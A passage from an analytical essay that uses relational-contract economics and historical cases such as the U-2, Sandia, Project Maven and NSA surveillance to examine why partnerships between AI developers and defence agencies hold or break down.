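The agency's temptation to break its promise also depends on what it could still do with the model afterward. Baker and colleagues study a simpler case, in which a supplier uses an asset, such as a machine, to make a good for a buyer. The good's value to the buyer may be high or low, and so may its value to anyone else. The buyer and supplier can observe both values, but a court can't verify them. The buyer promises a bonus if the good's value to the buyer is high, and whoever owns the asset owns the good.

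If the buyer owns the asset, it can take the good and save the whole bonus by refusing to pay it. If the supplier owns the asset, a buyer that refuses the bonus still has to bargain for the good. Baker and colleagues assume that the two would agree on a price halfway between the good's value to the buyer and its value elsewhere. The buyer then saves only the amount by which the bonus exceeds that price.

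Supplier ownership also has drawbacks. When the outside price is high, the supplier is tempted to abandon the agreed terms and demand more. It also has a reason to put effort into making the good attractive to other customers, even if that doesn't help this buyer.

Suppose, in the model, that high quality is worth 10 more to the buyer than low quality, and the parties want a bonus that gives the supplier the full incentive to provide high quality. If the buyer owns the asset, the two sides' largest temptations to break the promise add up to 10. If the supplier owns it, they add up to half of 10 plus half of the swing in the good's outside value. Supplier ownership makes the promise easier to keep if that swing is 2, because the total is then 6, but buyer ownership is better if the swing is 16, because the total is then 13.

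At low enough interest rates, ownership doesn't matter, because future cooperation is worth more than the gain from breaking the promise under either arrangement. Ownership matters at intermediate rates, where only one arrangement can sustain the promise. High political turnover can push a partnership into that range.

AI agreements rarely transfer ownership of a model, but ownership in this analysis means control over the good. Baker and colleagues point out that the "asset" could be just legal title to the good. A contract that compels the supplier to deliver would have the same effect as ownership by the buyer. By that standard, the Pentagon nearly owned the Claude models on its networks, since Anthropic could not switch them off even if the Pentagon crossed a red line. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement, as the company describes it, is closer to ownership by the supplier.

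If the developer in the earlier example could stop the service soon after a breach, breaking the limit might bring the agency only 5 instead of 7, and its temptation would fall from 3 to 1. But the developer could also threaten to stop the service during an operation. If that threat would win it concessions worth 7, compared with the 2 it gets by cooperating, its own temptation would rise from 1 to 5. Future cooperation is worth only about 4 to the developer, so the developer's promise would now fail.

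This makes the Pentagon's objection to a supplier's veto easier to understand. Its officials need only think that a developer would gain a great deal by threatening to withdraw at a bad moment, even if they don't think it is hostile. The developer has an equally good reason to fear handing over a model that it cannot withdraw. Changing who controls the model reduces one danger and increases the other, and which matters more depends on how much each side would gain by breaking its promise.

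### Moving the gains to the side that needs them

The parties can sometimes use a bonus to keep a promise from failing. Suppose that careful testing, of a kind no court could assess, costs the developer 5 in a period. Its future dealings with the agency are worth only 4, so it cuts corners. The agency now promises to pay 2 extra at the end of each period in which it is satisfied, and lowers the basic price by 2 so that neither side's overall payoff changes. Skipping the tests would still save the developer 5, but it would lose the bonus of 2. The net gain of 3 is less than the 4 it would lose in future dealings, so it tests carefully. The agency could save 2 by withholding the bonus, but it would lose future dealings worth 7.9, so it keeps its promise too.

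In general, the promise holds if the developer's future gains are at least the cost minus the bonus and the agency's future gains are at least the bonus. Adding the two conditions cancels the bonus, so the parties' combined future gains must be at least the cost. Here the combined gains are 11.9 and the cost is 5, so the condition is met. How the parties divide the future gains no longer matters, because a discretionary payment can move the incentive to whichever side needs it.

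Economists often associate this pooling result with Jonathan Levin's 2003 paper on relational incentive contracts. Malcomson traces the argument to his 1989 employment model with MacLeod, and credits Levin with showing that, when circumstances don't change, the parties can do no better than to use the same terms every period. Malcomson warns that adding the conditions together works only if both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care about average payoffs and not how much those payoffs vary.

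Pooling would make even the wartime promise hold. In wartime the agency's temptation is 8 and the developer's is 1, a total of 9 against a combined future of 11.9. The agency's own future is worth only 7.9, slightly less than its temptation, so the developer has to pay the agency. A price cut of 1 after each wartime period in which the agency respected the limit would be enough. The agency would get 4 + 1 now and a future worth 7.9, a total of 12.9, compared with the 12 it could get by breaking the limit. The developer's temptation would rise to 2, still well below its future of 4.

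The Pentagon seems very unlikely to sign such an agreement. A company would in effect be paying the armed forces to restrain themselves during a war, and the commanders who had to show restraint would probably not get the money.

### Award fees

Public buyers have one well-established way to make discretionary payments to suppliers. This is the award fee, an extra payment for good performance, which officials judge after the work is done. FAR's *Subpart 16.4*, the part of the federal purchasing rules on incentive contracts, allows award fees when officials cannot usefully set objective targets in advance. The fee decision and the method for reaching it are both "unilateral decisions made solely at the discretion of the Government".

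That is close to the bonus in the economists' model. The rules set five performance ratings. For example, a contractor rated "excellent" earns 91 to 100 per cent of the money available for the period, one rated "good" earns 51 to 75 per cent, one rated "satisfactory" earns up to half, and one rated "unsatisfactory" earns nothing. With a pool of $10 million, officials could therefore give a "satisfactory" contractor that had met every requirement anything from very little to $5 million.

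Contractors have limited legal recourse over award fees. After two court decisions, a final rule in the Federal Register (1999) recognised that disputes over these fees fall under the Contract Disputes Act. The same rule added the wording that leaves the fee and the method for setting it to the government's sole discretion. A contractor can therefore bring a claim, but it will struggle to show that it was owed a better rating, so it has to rely mainly on the agency's wish to keep good suppliers.

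The discretion has limits. Officials must follow a written plan, give reasons for their rating and use criteria tied to cost, schedule and technical performance. They cannot carry an unearned fee over to a later period. An agency could probably treat a developer's early warning about a flaw in its model as technical performance, but it would have to say so in the plan. Some agencies can also revise the plan during the contract. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard clause, in its purchasing rules (EPAAR), lets the agency change the plan without the contractor's consent if it does so at least 30 days before the next evaluation period.

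Recent changes leave room for award fees at the Pentagon. Since 16 March 2026, its contracting officers have used a revised text instead of the codified rules on contract types, under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16*. In April, an executive order made fixed-price contracts the default across the government. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) sets out how agencies should apply it. Most Pentagon contracts of other types now need high-level approval if they are worth $100 million or more. A fixed-price contract with an award fee needs no such approval if the fee depends only on factors other than cost. National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026) predicts that agencies will use these contracts more often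 as a result.

The 2025 prototype awards lie outside these rules, so the parties to a similar agreement could write their own award fee. The fee might well encourage a developer to test carefully or report problems early. But it would do little to protect the developer's red lines, because it rewards the developer, and the promise most at risk in the example is the agency's. It would also give the agency another promise to break, since the agency could withhold the money as well as cross a red line. An agency that cannot be paid for its restraint must expect enough future benefit of its own from the relationship to keep its promise, however much the developer stands to gain.

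### What the condition cannot predict

The two sides may not cooperate even if both have plenty to lose. If the developer expects the agency to break its word, it will refuse to deal. If the agency expects a refusal whatever it does, it has no reason to behave better. Those expectations confirm each other even when d is 0.99. Game theorists have shown that when d is close enough to 1, almost any pattern of behavior that leaves both sides better off than their fallbacks can persist, including patterns that give nearly all the gains to one side. The condition is therefore necessary for a promise to last, but not sufficient.

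Malcomson notes that economists usually assume the parties will find an arrangement that neither could improve without hurting the other. Whether real parties do so has to be tested, and laboratory evidence is fairly encouraging. Malcomson describes a 2004 experiment by Brown and colleagues in which people acting as buyers stated a payment and the performance they wanted. When nobody enforced the agreements, performance was far higher between people who dealt with each other repeatedly than in one-off deals, though still below the level that enforcement produced. The freedom to drop a partner was important to this result.

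The participants also performed better than self-interest predicts. Their performance did not collapse in the final round, even though they knew it was the last, and it was higher where the partner had been generous earlier. So people seem to reward decent treatment for its own sake. But the sessions lasted only a few hours, and each participant spent their own earnings. The two sides also knew exactly what they had asked of each other, whereas a developer and an agency may interpret "surveillance" differently and each mistake the other's good faith for a breach.

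The agency in the model, like a participant in a laboratory experiment, makes its own decisions and bears the consequences. The real Pentagon is made up of many people with different interests. A commander may gain from breaking a limit while a procurement office deals with the angry developer. An officer who moves to another post next month may lose nothing by breaking it. The procurement office may care about the next ten years of dealings with the developer, but it has no authority over the operation.

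Baker and colleagues suggest that creating, communicating and changing relational contracts is a natural part of a manager's job. A manager can do this only with some power over the people tempted to break them. If the official who gave the developer an assurance lacks that power, the agency may break its promise over a temptation of 3 even when the agency as a whole has 7.9 to lose.

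## Why do relationships fail when both sides gain from them?

In the invented example, an agency whose future dealings are worth 7.9 resists a temptation worth 3. That calculation assumes that the developer can tell a breach from an accident and knows how much the agency gives up by keeping its promise. It also assumes that the two sides agree on what the agency promised and that neither acts out of resentment. If any of these assumptions is false, a relationship can fail even though both sides would gain by continuing it.

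### When bad luck looks like cheating

Suppose a developer runs classifiers on an agency's prompts but cannot see why an analyst wrote them. A burst of flagged prompts may mean that the agency has crossed a red line, or that staff are typing alarming questions while rehearsing their response to a terrorist attack. The developer has to decide whether to react to prompts that are probably innocent.

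Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied the same problem in cartels, which are groups of firms that keep prices high by limiting output. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce. A low price may mean that a rival is secretly overproducing, or only that demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, they all compete for a fixed time and then limit output again.

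No firm in this model ever cheats, because the threat of a price war deters them all. Every price war therefore starts with weak demand, and the firms go through with it even though they know this. If they excused low prices whenever they believed one another innocent, a firm could overproduce at no risk, and firms would stop restraining output. In one illustration, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and each price war lasts ten weeks. The industry then has about one price war a year, and these figures are close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s. For Green and Porter, price wars can hold a cartel together, whereas economists had usually taken them as evidence that it was falling apart.

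Their cartel differs from an AI partnership in several ways. For example, its members cannot punish a single suspect, whereas a developer knows exactly whom to suspect. But the reason for punishing even when nobody has cheated is the same. Suppose flags exceed an agreed level in 10 per cent of periods when the agency respects the limit, and in 60 per cent when it doesn't. After each such alarm, the developer suspends cooperation, and both sides get 0 until it resumes.

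The agency gains 3 by breaking the limit, but doing so raises the chance of a suspension by 50 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.95, the agency loses about 3.5 from a one-period suspension, so the added risk is an expected loss of about 1.75, too little to deter a breach. It loses about 6.3 from a two-period suspension, and the expected loss of about 3.15 is just enough. The agency then keeps its promise, but a false alarm still triggers a suspension in one cooperative period out of ten. On average, the two sides lose two periods in every twelve to punishing breaches that never happened.

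Political turnover makes false alarms far more damaging. With a turnover rate of 30 per cent, the developer must threaten to suspend cooperation for six periods to deter the agency. If a false alarm triggers that suspension, the understanding has less than a one in ten chance of surviving until cooperation resumes.

Levin's 2003 paper has a related result about subjective judgements. Suppose an agency promises a bonus when a model performs well in operations, but the results are classified and only the agency sees them. The agency could call every period a failure and keep the money. It has a reason to lie unless it loses as much from a bad verdict as from a good one. It can't pay the developer the same amount either way, because the developer would then have no reason to do good work. So after a bad verdict, the agency has to lose something that the developer doesn't receive.

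Levin proved that the best contract in this situation ends the relationship after poor performance. If the agency saves a bonus of 2 by reporting failure, and its future with the developer is worth 8, a one in four chance that the relationship ends after such a report is enough to keep the agency honest. Both sides lose if the relationship ends, and the developer may have done nothing wrong and simply had a bad period. This waste occurs because the agency's verdict is private. If both sides could see the same test results, the agency could reduce the bonus after a bad period and continue the relationship.

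### When an emergency looks like an excuse

A party that breaks a promise for a good reason may be unable to prove it. *Managing conflicts in relational contracts* (Li and Matouschek, 2013) models a manager who has promised a worker bonuses. Paying is especially costly in some periods, perhaps because the firm urgently needs the cash elsewhere, and only the manager knows when. *The Perils of Breaking Promises to Employees* (Government Executive, 2013) describes how hard it is for workers to tell a firm that is short of money from one that is just being cheap.

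If the worker accepted every excuse for a missed bonus, the manager would always make one. The worker therefore has to reduce effort after each missed bonus, even a justified one. Knowing this, the manager pays when she can afford to and accepts lower effort when she can't. Effort and expected profits decline gradually during a run of bad periods and recover at once when the conflict ends. The manager can soften a conflict by combining informal promises with formal commitments and changing the mix as the conflict goes on, but a shortage of cash limits how well she can do this.

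In a secret AI deployment, the agency is in the manager's position. Suppose it tells the developer that it must set aside a limit for a week because of a hostage crisis whose details are classified. The agency gains 3 from setting the limit aside in an ordinary week and 8 in a real crisis. If the developer responds by withdrawing some engineers and delaying the next model, and the agency loses a total of 5 as a result, the agency will claim a crisis only when there is one.

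The developer can then believe the claim, but it must still impose the penalty, because otherwise the agency would gain by declaring false crises. Officials who know that the crisis was real will probably see the penalty as disloyal, and the developer can't show them that it had to respond this way. Each side may also want to protect a reputation for patriotism or principle, which makes the apparent disloyalty harder to forgive.

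To repair the damage, the agency has to do something it would be unwilling to do if the crisis were still going on or had never happened. For instance, it could restore the limit and let a cleared engineer check the logs. It may be unable to pay compensation, the manager's simplest remedy, because officials can seldom use money that Congress provided for one purpose to make up for a broken promise about another.

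### When the two sides understood different promises

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides know what counts as a breach. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, separate two problems that the parties to any relational contract have to solve. Credibility is whether the other party believes you will keep your promise, and clarity is whether they understand what you promised. A party can sometimes gain credibility immediately, but clarity may take years.

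The economist Oliver Williamson once described relational contracts to Gibbons as "deals that start when you sign them". Each side has to learn its own duties, how the other side could break the promise, how each side could respond, and what everyone would gain or lose. Two partners who have always cooperated have never seen a breach or a punishment, so they have to guess at both.

Gibbons and Henderson's most telling case is Credit Suisse's purchase of First Boston, an American investment bank. For two years the whole industry did badly, and Credit Suisse paid low bonuses, in line with those at rival banks. In the third year First Boston did better than before but worse than its competitors, so Credit Suisse paid bonuses that were higher than before but lower than at other banks. The bankers were outraged because they thought the policy was to match the market, while Credit Suisse thought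 it was to pay for performance. Both policies had required the same bonuses in the first two years, so neither side had noticed the difference. Credit Suisse kept to its own interpretation, and many prominent bankers left.

A relationship can survive the discovery of a misunderstanding. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, had paid its Cleveland workers a share of profits for decades when its new foreign factories began to lose large sums. Until then, nobody had needed to ask whether a "fair" bonus depended on profits in Cleveland or in the whole company. The company chose Cleveland's profits and borrowed money to pay the bonuses. This clarified the agreement, and it also helped the company's credibility because workers could see that the decision was expensive. Credit Suisse's interpretation saved it money, so the bankers had reason to suspect an excuse. Gibbons and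 Henderson think relational contracts are hardest to build when problems of clarity and credibility combine in this way, because a party that sees something unexpected can't tell a misunderstanding from a trick.

The same thing could happen with a targeting system. Suppose a developer and an agency agree that a person will approve every target the model proposes. For two years the system proposes a few targets a day, and an officer studies each one. Then a war begins and it proposes a thousand a day. The officer looks over the list, checks a sample and approves the rest together. The agency believes that a person has approved every target, while the developer believes that the agency has broken its promise. This disagreement did not surface in the first two years, when the officer had time to study each target. If the approvals are secret, the developer may first learn how they are done from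 a newspaper, in the middle of the war.

Years of smooth dealings are therefore weaker evidence of a shared understanding than they seem, particularly if the work has been routine. *Relationship Building*, a theoretical article about consultants and their clients, similarly implies that the chance of a break-up may jump when the two sides take on a riskier project. In its model, they do best to start with safe projects and move on to riskier ones, and the chance of a break-up otherwise falls as they go.

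*Building an Equilibrium*, by Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment on whether agreeing on broad principles in advance helps buyers and sellers adapt to change. Pairs traded over several periods, knowing that conditions would change but not how. Before trading, they could make a non-binding agreement about the whole game, and the experimenters prompted some pairs to state principles. After the change, more of the prompted pairs settled immediately on the efficient quality. But the prompt did not help them agree on prices, and the resulting conflicts wiped out any lasting benefit. An agency and a developer might likewise agree easily that a model should be accurate but still quarrel over who should pay to make it so.

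### When a party feels short-changed

People sometimes cooperate less because they feel cheated, even if nobody has broken a promise and they gain nothing by cooperating less. In *Contracts as Reference Points*, Hart and Moore (2008) distinguish "perfunctory" performance, which stays within the letter of a contract, from "consummate" performance, which keeps to its spirit. Courts can enforce only the first. Hart and Moore assume that people gladly provide consummate performance when they get what they feel entitled to, and hold some of it back when they feel short-changed. They call this shading, and working to rule is a familiar example.

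The contract is the reference point for what people feel entitled to. Nobody resents missing an outcome that the contract ruled out. But if the contract allows several outcomes, each side may feel entitled to the one it likes best.

Suppose an agency can set a developer's fee anywhere from 10 to 20 once the work has begun. The developer hopes for 20 and the agency for 10. If the agency sets it at 14, the developer is 6 short and the agency is 4 short. If each side responds by shading, and this imposes a loss on the other equal to half its own shortfall, the agency loses 3 and the developer loses 2, a total of 5. The total would be 5 at any other fee in the range, because the two shortfalls always add up to 10. The parties can reduce it only by narrowing the range, which makes it harder to adapt to events.

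Hart and Moore therefore expect parties to fix the terms over which their interests conflict most, such as price, and to leave others open. Agreements with "any lawful use" clauses instead leave open the permitted uses, on which the developer and the agency disagree most sharply.

An agency might use such a clause for a lawful project that the developer's engineers find repugnant. The engineers might still turn up on time, fix every fault the agency reports and answer every question, but not mention that the model makes more mistakes in a dialect the analysts have just started to work with. No court would find a breach, and the agency may never know what it has lost. The agency can shade too, perhaps by no longer telling the developer which answers were wrong.

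Hart and Moore admitted that their psychological assumptions were strong and that no single experiment supported them. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the assumptions in 12 sessions with 328 students in Zurich. A buyer chose between a rigid contract with one fixed price and a flexible contract with a range of prices. Two sellers then competed in an auction that set the fixed price or the bottom of the range. After the auction, the seller's costs turned out to be either low (20 points, with a probability of 80 per cent) or high (80 points). Under a flexible contract, the buyer then picked a price from the range. Finally, the seller chose to deliver normal or low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 points more and reduced the product's value to the buyer from 140 to 100.

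Purely selfish sellers would never deliver low quality, since it costs them money. Buyers would then always choose the flexible contract, because the fixed price was too low to allow any trade when costs were high. But the students playing sellers delivered low quality fairly often under flexible contracts, depending on the price they got, and almost never under rigid ones. Buyers seem to have expected this. When costs were low, they paid an average of 51 under flexible contracts, although the auctions had set the minimum price at about 40. Rigid contracts were more profitable for buyers, even though they made trade impossible a fifth of the time.

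Two variations support Hart and Moore's explanation. Sellers shaded less when the experimenters lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95. When a random draw replaced the auction, with prices taken from the earlier auctions, sellers shaded significantly even under rigid contracts. So people seem to accept a hard bargain more readily if competition produced it. A developer may resent a clause less if it conceded the clause while bidding against rivals than if an official imposed it by memo.

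The experimenters regrouped the students at random every period, so the sellers had no relationship to protect, and the grievance must have had some effect of its own. But these were students playing for about 59 Swiss francs each, and only sellers could shade. *How Do Informal Agreements and Renegotiation Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, by the same economists, found that the main effect persisted when participants could also make informal agreements and renegotiate. It is uncertain whether the effect is as strong in a company with lawyers, shareholders and a large defence contract. Engineers who care about how people use their work might well react more strongly than students arguing over a price.

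### Do written terms crowd out trust?

If vague promises cause misunderstandings and grievances, one remedy is to put more of the agreement in writing. Economists and management scholars disagree about whether this supports or damages the informal relationship.

A relationship can fail because the alternative to it is too good. *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* (Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, 2022) points out that parties who fall out can often still deal with each other under an ordinary enforceable contract. The better that contract is, the less they lose by breaking their informal promises. Suppose the agency gets 4 in each period of full cooperation and could get 3 from a formal contract after a breach. With the 30 per cent turnover rate, future cooperation is worth only about 2 more to the agency than the formal contract, which is less than the 3 it would gain immediately by breaking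 its promise. The informal promise therefore fails, and the agency gets 3 in each period. If the formal contract had been worth only 2, the agency would have kept its promise and received 4.

Written terms can also cause offence. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an experiment that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006, one player had 120 points and could give some to a partner, who received double the amount. The partner could first impose a minimum gift. Players gave about 25 points on average when left free, but only about 12 when the partner imposed a minimum of 5. When the possible minimum was 20, they gave about 27 if left free and about 25 if it was imposed. The lower minimum did more harm because it signalled distrust but guaranteed the partner very little.

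Evidence from real contracts points the other way. In 2002 Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger published a survey of managers who bought information services from outside firms. Managers with more customised contracts also relied more on cooperation and open communication, and the combination was associated with better performance. This is a correlation, and partners who already get on well may find it easier to write a detailed contract together. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that detailed terms usually destroy goodwill. The Zurich experiment also supports using precise terms, since sellers shaded least when the contract left nothing to argue about.

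*Rulebooks in Relational Contracts*, by Li and colleagues, offers a way to combine the two views. In its model, a firm whose credibility has suffered a shock can no longer motivate workers to use their initiative, so it relies instead on rules that produce satisfactory work. The rules help the relationship survive, but it is less efficient afterwards. By analogy, an agency under new leaders might keep a partnership going with a fixed list of approved uses but lose the engineers' suggestions for better ones.

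The danger of an over-comfortable formal contract seems small for military AI, because courts would struggle to enforce the terms that matter most for safety. Giving offence is a more serious risk, especially with terms that express suspicion but prevent little. A vague ban on misuse may resemble the minimum of 5. Worked cases are probably the most useful things to write down, such as what counts as approving a target when there are a thousand a day. They clarify the agreement without implying that either side intends to cheat.

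### Telling the causes apart

Each cause of failure tends to leave different evidence, which can help in interpreting the history of a real partnership. Ordinary temptation tends to produce a breach when the gain is unusually large or when one side already expects the relationship to end. Secrecy hides much of the evidence, and the parties' public statements are unreliable. A party that broke a promise on purpose has reason to call it a misunderstanding, and a party may accuse the other of bad faith because it misunderstood. The timing of events and the terms on which cooperation resumes are usually more informative.

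| Cause | Signs to look for | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck that looks like cheating | A suspension follows an alarm or a bad result, lasts for a limited time and ends without new terms | The injured side has direct proof of a deliberate breach |
| A verdict that only one side can check | The relationship ends after poor performance that the other side never saw | Both sides had the same test results |
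| An emergency that looks like an excuse | One side repeatedly pleads necessity; cooperation declines in steps and recovers at once after a costly gesture | Cooperation was complete until a sudden break |
| An unclear promise | A long calm ends with the first unusual case, and both sides sincerely claim to have kept the agreement | The parties had already discussed such a case and knew that they disagreed |
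| Grievance | Both sides obey the contract, but advice, speed and favours decline after a decision that one of them thinks unfair | The unhappy side goes on giving help that the contract doesn't require |

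## What do earlier partnerships show?

Governments relied on private suppliers for secret and dangerous work long before AI models existed. Lockheed built spy planes for the CIA and AT&T ran a nuclear weapons laboratory, each for about two decades or more. Four later partnerships came under strain or broke: those between Google and the Pentagon, internet companies and the National Security Agency, Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit, and SpaceX and the US government.

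### The U-2

In November 1954 President Eisenhower approved a plan to photograph the Soviet Union from a plane flying at 70,000 feet. The CIA (1992) told the story in a secret internal history. Lockheed had designed the plane on its own initiative, and the Air Force had turned it down. By the time the government wanted it, Lockheed was very busy. Its managers therefore told the designer, Kelly Johnson, to go to Washington and listen but commit to nothing. Johnson won the managers over by telling them that an official had more or less drafted him.

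By 3 December Johnson had 25 engineers at work without a contract. That day, CIA and Air Force officials met to organise the project. Richard Bissell, who ran it for the CIA, asked who would pay Lockheed for the airframes. Nobody answered, and everybody looked at him. A short letter contract followed on 22 December. Before the formal contract came in March 1955, Bissell posted a cheque for $1.25 million to Johnson's home so that work could continue (Richelson 2013, *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*).

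The contract left most of the design to Lockheed. The CIA specified how the plane should perform, rather than setting rigid technical specifications as the Air Force normally did, and Johnson agreed that the CIA's approach would save a lot of money. Lockheed had asked for $26 million, but the CIA's lawyer said the agency could budget only $22.5 million. They settled on a fixed price of that amount, with a review three-quarters of the way through to see whether costs would exceed it. If costs had exceeded the price, the two sides would presumably have had to renegotiate.

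Lockheed and the CIA never needed the review. Lockheed delivered on time and under budget, according to the less censored copy of the history that the CIA released in 2013. In 1958 the two sides agreed on a final price of $18,977,597 for the original 20 aircraft, including a profit of $1,952,055. The total was about 16 per cent less than the contract allowed. According to the history, this was partly because Lockheed already had tooling for the F-104 fighter, and only the wings and tail were new. Chris Pocock, a British historian of the U-2, doubts that only those parts were new, because a change of engine also altered the rear fuselage.

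Lockheed had reasons to be careful with the CIA's money. At first it could have lost the job, because the Air Force did not cancel a rival design, the Bell X-16, until the U-2 was flying. Then, early in 1958, Bissell asked Lockheed and a competitor, Convair, for ideas for a faster successor, and both worked on them unpaid. Lockheed was therefore settling the U-2 bill while competing for a contract that turned out to be worth more than eight times as much. The CIA, for its part, stood to lose its best view of Soviet weapons.

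A failure by Lockheed would have been obvious, because the plane had to reach 70,000 feet. Lockheed mechanics also went with the aircraft to their bases, and the project's 1955 staffing plan gave 156 of its 357 posts to contractors' staff.

The successor, which the CIA called OXCART, put more strain on the relationship. Some CIA officials preferred Convair's design, which was harder to see on radar. Lockheed's was cheaper, but in *Archangel*, the CIA's chief historian, Robarge (2012), considers the companies' track records decisive, because Convair had run late and over budget on a bomber. Lockheed then ran late and over budget on OXCART. It had quoted $96.6 million for 12 aircraft, and the CIA eventually agreed to $161.2 million for ten, double the price per plane. The contract had allowed for this by letting the parties reassess costs.

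Robarge partly credits OXCART's eventual success to "complete trust between customer and contractor". But the CIA also placed a senior aeronautical engineer at Lockheed to keep watch. An engineer there could see what caused delays, such as titanium so poor that Lockheed had to reject most of the early deliveries. The CIA could therefore tell bad luck from cheating, which the cartel members in Green and Porter's model cannot do. The CIA stopped flying U-2s in 1974, when it handed its remaining aircraft to the Air Force, but not because of a broken promise.

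### Sandia

Sandia, in New Mexico, grew out of the Los Alamos laboratory's division for assembling atomic bombs. The University of California ran it until 1949 but wanted to leave because its regents thought a university should not make weapons in peacetime. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body then in charge of nuclear weapons, wanted AT&T to take over. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, had both a research arm, Bell Laboratories, and a manufacturer, Western Electric. Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, describing the job as "an exceptional service in the national interest".

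Wilson pointed out that the Justice Department had just sued AT&T under antitrust law, seeking to separate the very companies whose combination made AT&T suitable for Sandia. According to Furman's (1988) *Contracting in the National Interest*, a history that Sandia published, antitrust officials told the commission that they had no objection to the contract, and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, then spoke to Truman and reported back to Wilson. Wilson noted that Lilienthal had implied that AT&T could carry on "without further attack".

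AT&T may have thought it had an understanding about the lawsuit, but Lilienthal could speak only for the commission and had no authority over the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers. The department refused AT&T's request for a postponement, although in practice the case stood still until 1951. In 1956 AT&T had to accept strict regulation but kept Western Electric.

The written contract was also unusually loose. Fred Lack of Western Electric disliked the commission's "fat" first draft and thought a page might be enough. He also objected to detailed cost rules, so the contract instead required managers to follow "good industrial practice". The government would reimburse nearly everything and accept liability for accidents. It could refuse to pay only in cases of "willful misconduct or bad faith" by the corporation's controlling officers.

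AT&T insisted on taking no profit or fee. Wilson feared that people would accuse the company of profiting from weapons, as they had accused DuPont. General James McCormack, who handled military matters for the commission, would have preferred to pay a fee so that the commission could "make AT&T pay for blunders". An award fee gives an agency this kind of leverage today.

Without a fee, AT&T had no direct financial reward for good work, but it also gained nothing by cutting corners, because any savings went to the government. The more likely failure was neglect, since AT&T might have kept its best people for the telephone business. It did send a small number of senior staff to Sandia: 14 at the start, about 70 by 1953 and 13 in 1987. All nine of Sandia's presidents by then had come from Bell Laboratories or Western Electric.

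Furman thinks that AT&T had "little to gain except governmental good will". That good will was valuable to a company that the same government was trying to break up, and Furman also notes that the Defense Department became AT&T's ally in later antitrust battles. The commission had less to fear from a bad manager than most customers do, because it owned the buildings, could demand the records and could bring in another company without losing the laboratory. It never had to use that power against AT&T. The parties renewed the contract for more than four decades, until AT&T decided to leave. AT&T handed over management of the laboratory to the company that is now Lockheed Martin on 1 October 1993, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia and Its Management Contractor*.

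### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to internal emails leaked the following spring, Google's share was about $15 million, and the programme might grow to $250 million a year. Even $250 million was less than 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, but Google's cloud business hoped the deal would help it enter a government market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated.

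Most of Google's staff did not know about the company's Maven contract with the Pentagon until the technology site Gizmodo reported it in March 2018 (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that "Google should not be in the business of war" (Common Dreams, 2018), and some resigned. On 1 June, the head of the cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that "there will be no follow-on to Maven", according to BloombergQuint's *Google Won't Renew Pentagon AI Drone Deal After Staff Backlash* (2018).

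Neither Google nor the Pentagon broke the Maven contract, and Google planned to keep working on it until it expired in March 2019. The two sides had no written agreement on whether there would be another contract or whether Google's engineers would consent to the work, and the managers who signed could not promise that consent. For Google, the risk of losing engineers it could not easily replace outweighed the income from Maven. The Pentagon lost a strong partner but found others, and Palantir later built the Maven system that military staff use now.

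The Intercept (2018) reported at the time that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Later that month Google published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It dropped that commitment in 2025 and signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon a year later, again over the objections of its staff. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, concludes that the employees' leverage now "appears limited". In 2018, neither the Pentagon nor its critics inside Google could have known how long the company's refusal would last.

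### Internet companies and the NSA

American internet companies had to give the NSA data about foreign targets when ordered to under surveillance law. Court papers unsealed in 2014 show that the government threatened Yahoo in 2008 with fines of $250,000 a day for resisting. No document promised the companies anything in return, but many of their executives seem to have assumed that an agency with a legal way to obtain their data would not also take it secretly.

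In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists thousands of its secret documents. The first stories described the legal orders. In October the Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart had been copying data from the private cables between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. The companies found this much worse. Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company was outraged. In December Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, wrote that government snooping might now be an "advanced persistent threat", a term security engineers normally use for skilled and well-funded hackers.

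The NSA maintained that it collected data abroad lawfully, so it could deny breaking any promise. Gibbons and Henderson would call this a problem of clarity as well as credibility, because nobody had discussed what the agency would not do. The companies also could not have easily detected the copying, which they learned of from a leak.

The companies could not leave the relationship, since the law still compelled them to answer orders, but they could make other surveillance harder. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft encrypted the traffic between their data centres, and in 2014 Apple began selling phones that it could not itself unlock. Eight large companies also campaigned together for legal limits on surveillance. The encryption was a protest, but it also made commercial sense because the companies had foreign customers to reassure. The NSA lost easy access to some data and the willing help of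 engineers who had previously done more than the law required.

Business with the American intelligence agencies recovered, and the encryption stayed in place. In 2020 the CIA chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM to supply the agencies with cloud computing.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft had sold cloud services to Israel's defence ministry for years. In May 2025, after protests by its staff, the company announced that a review had found no evidence that the ministry had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own computers.

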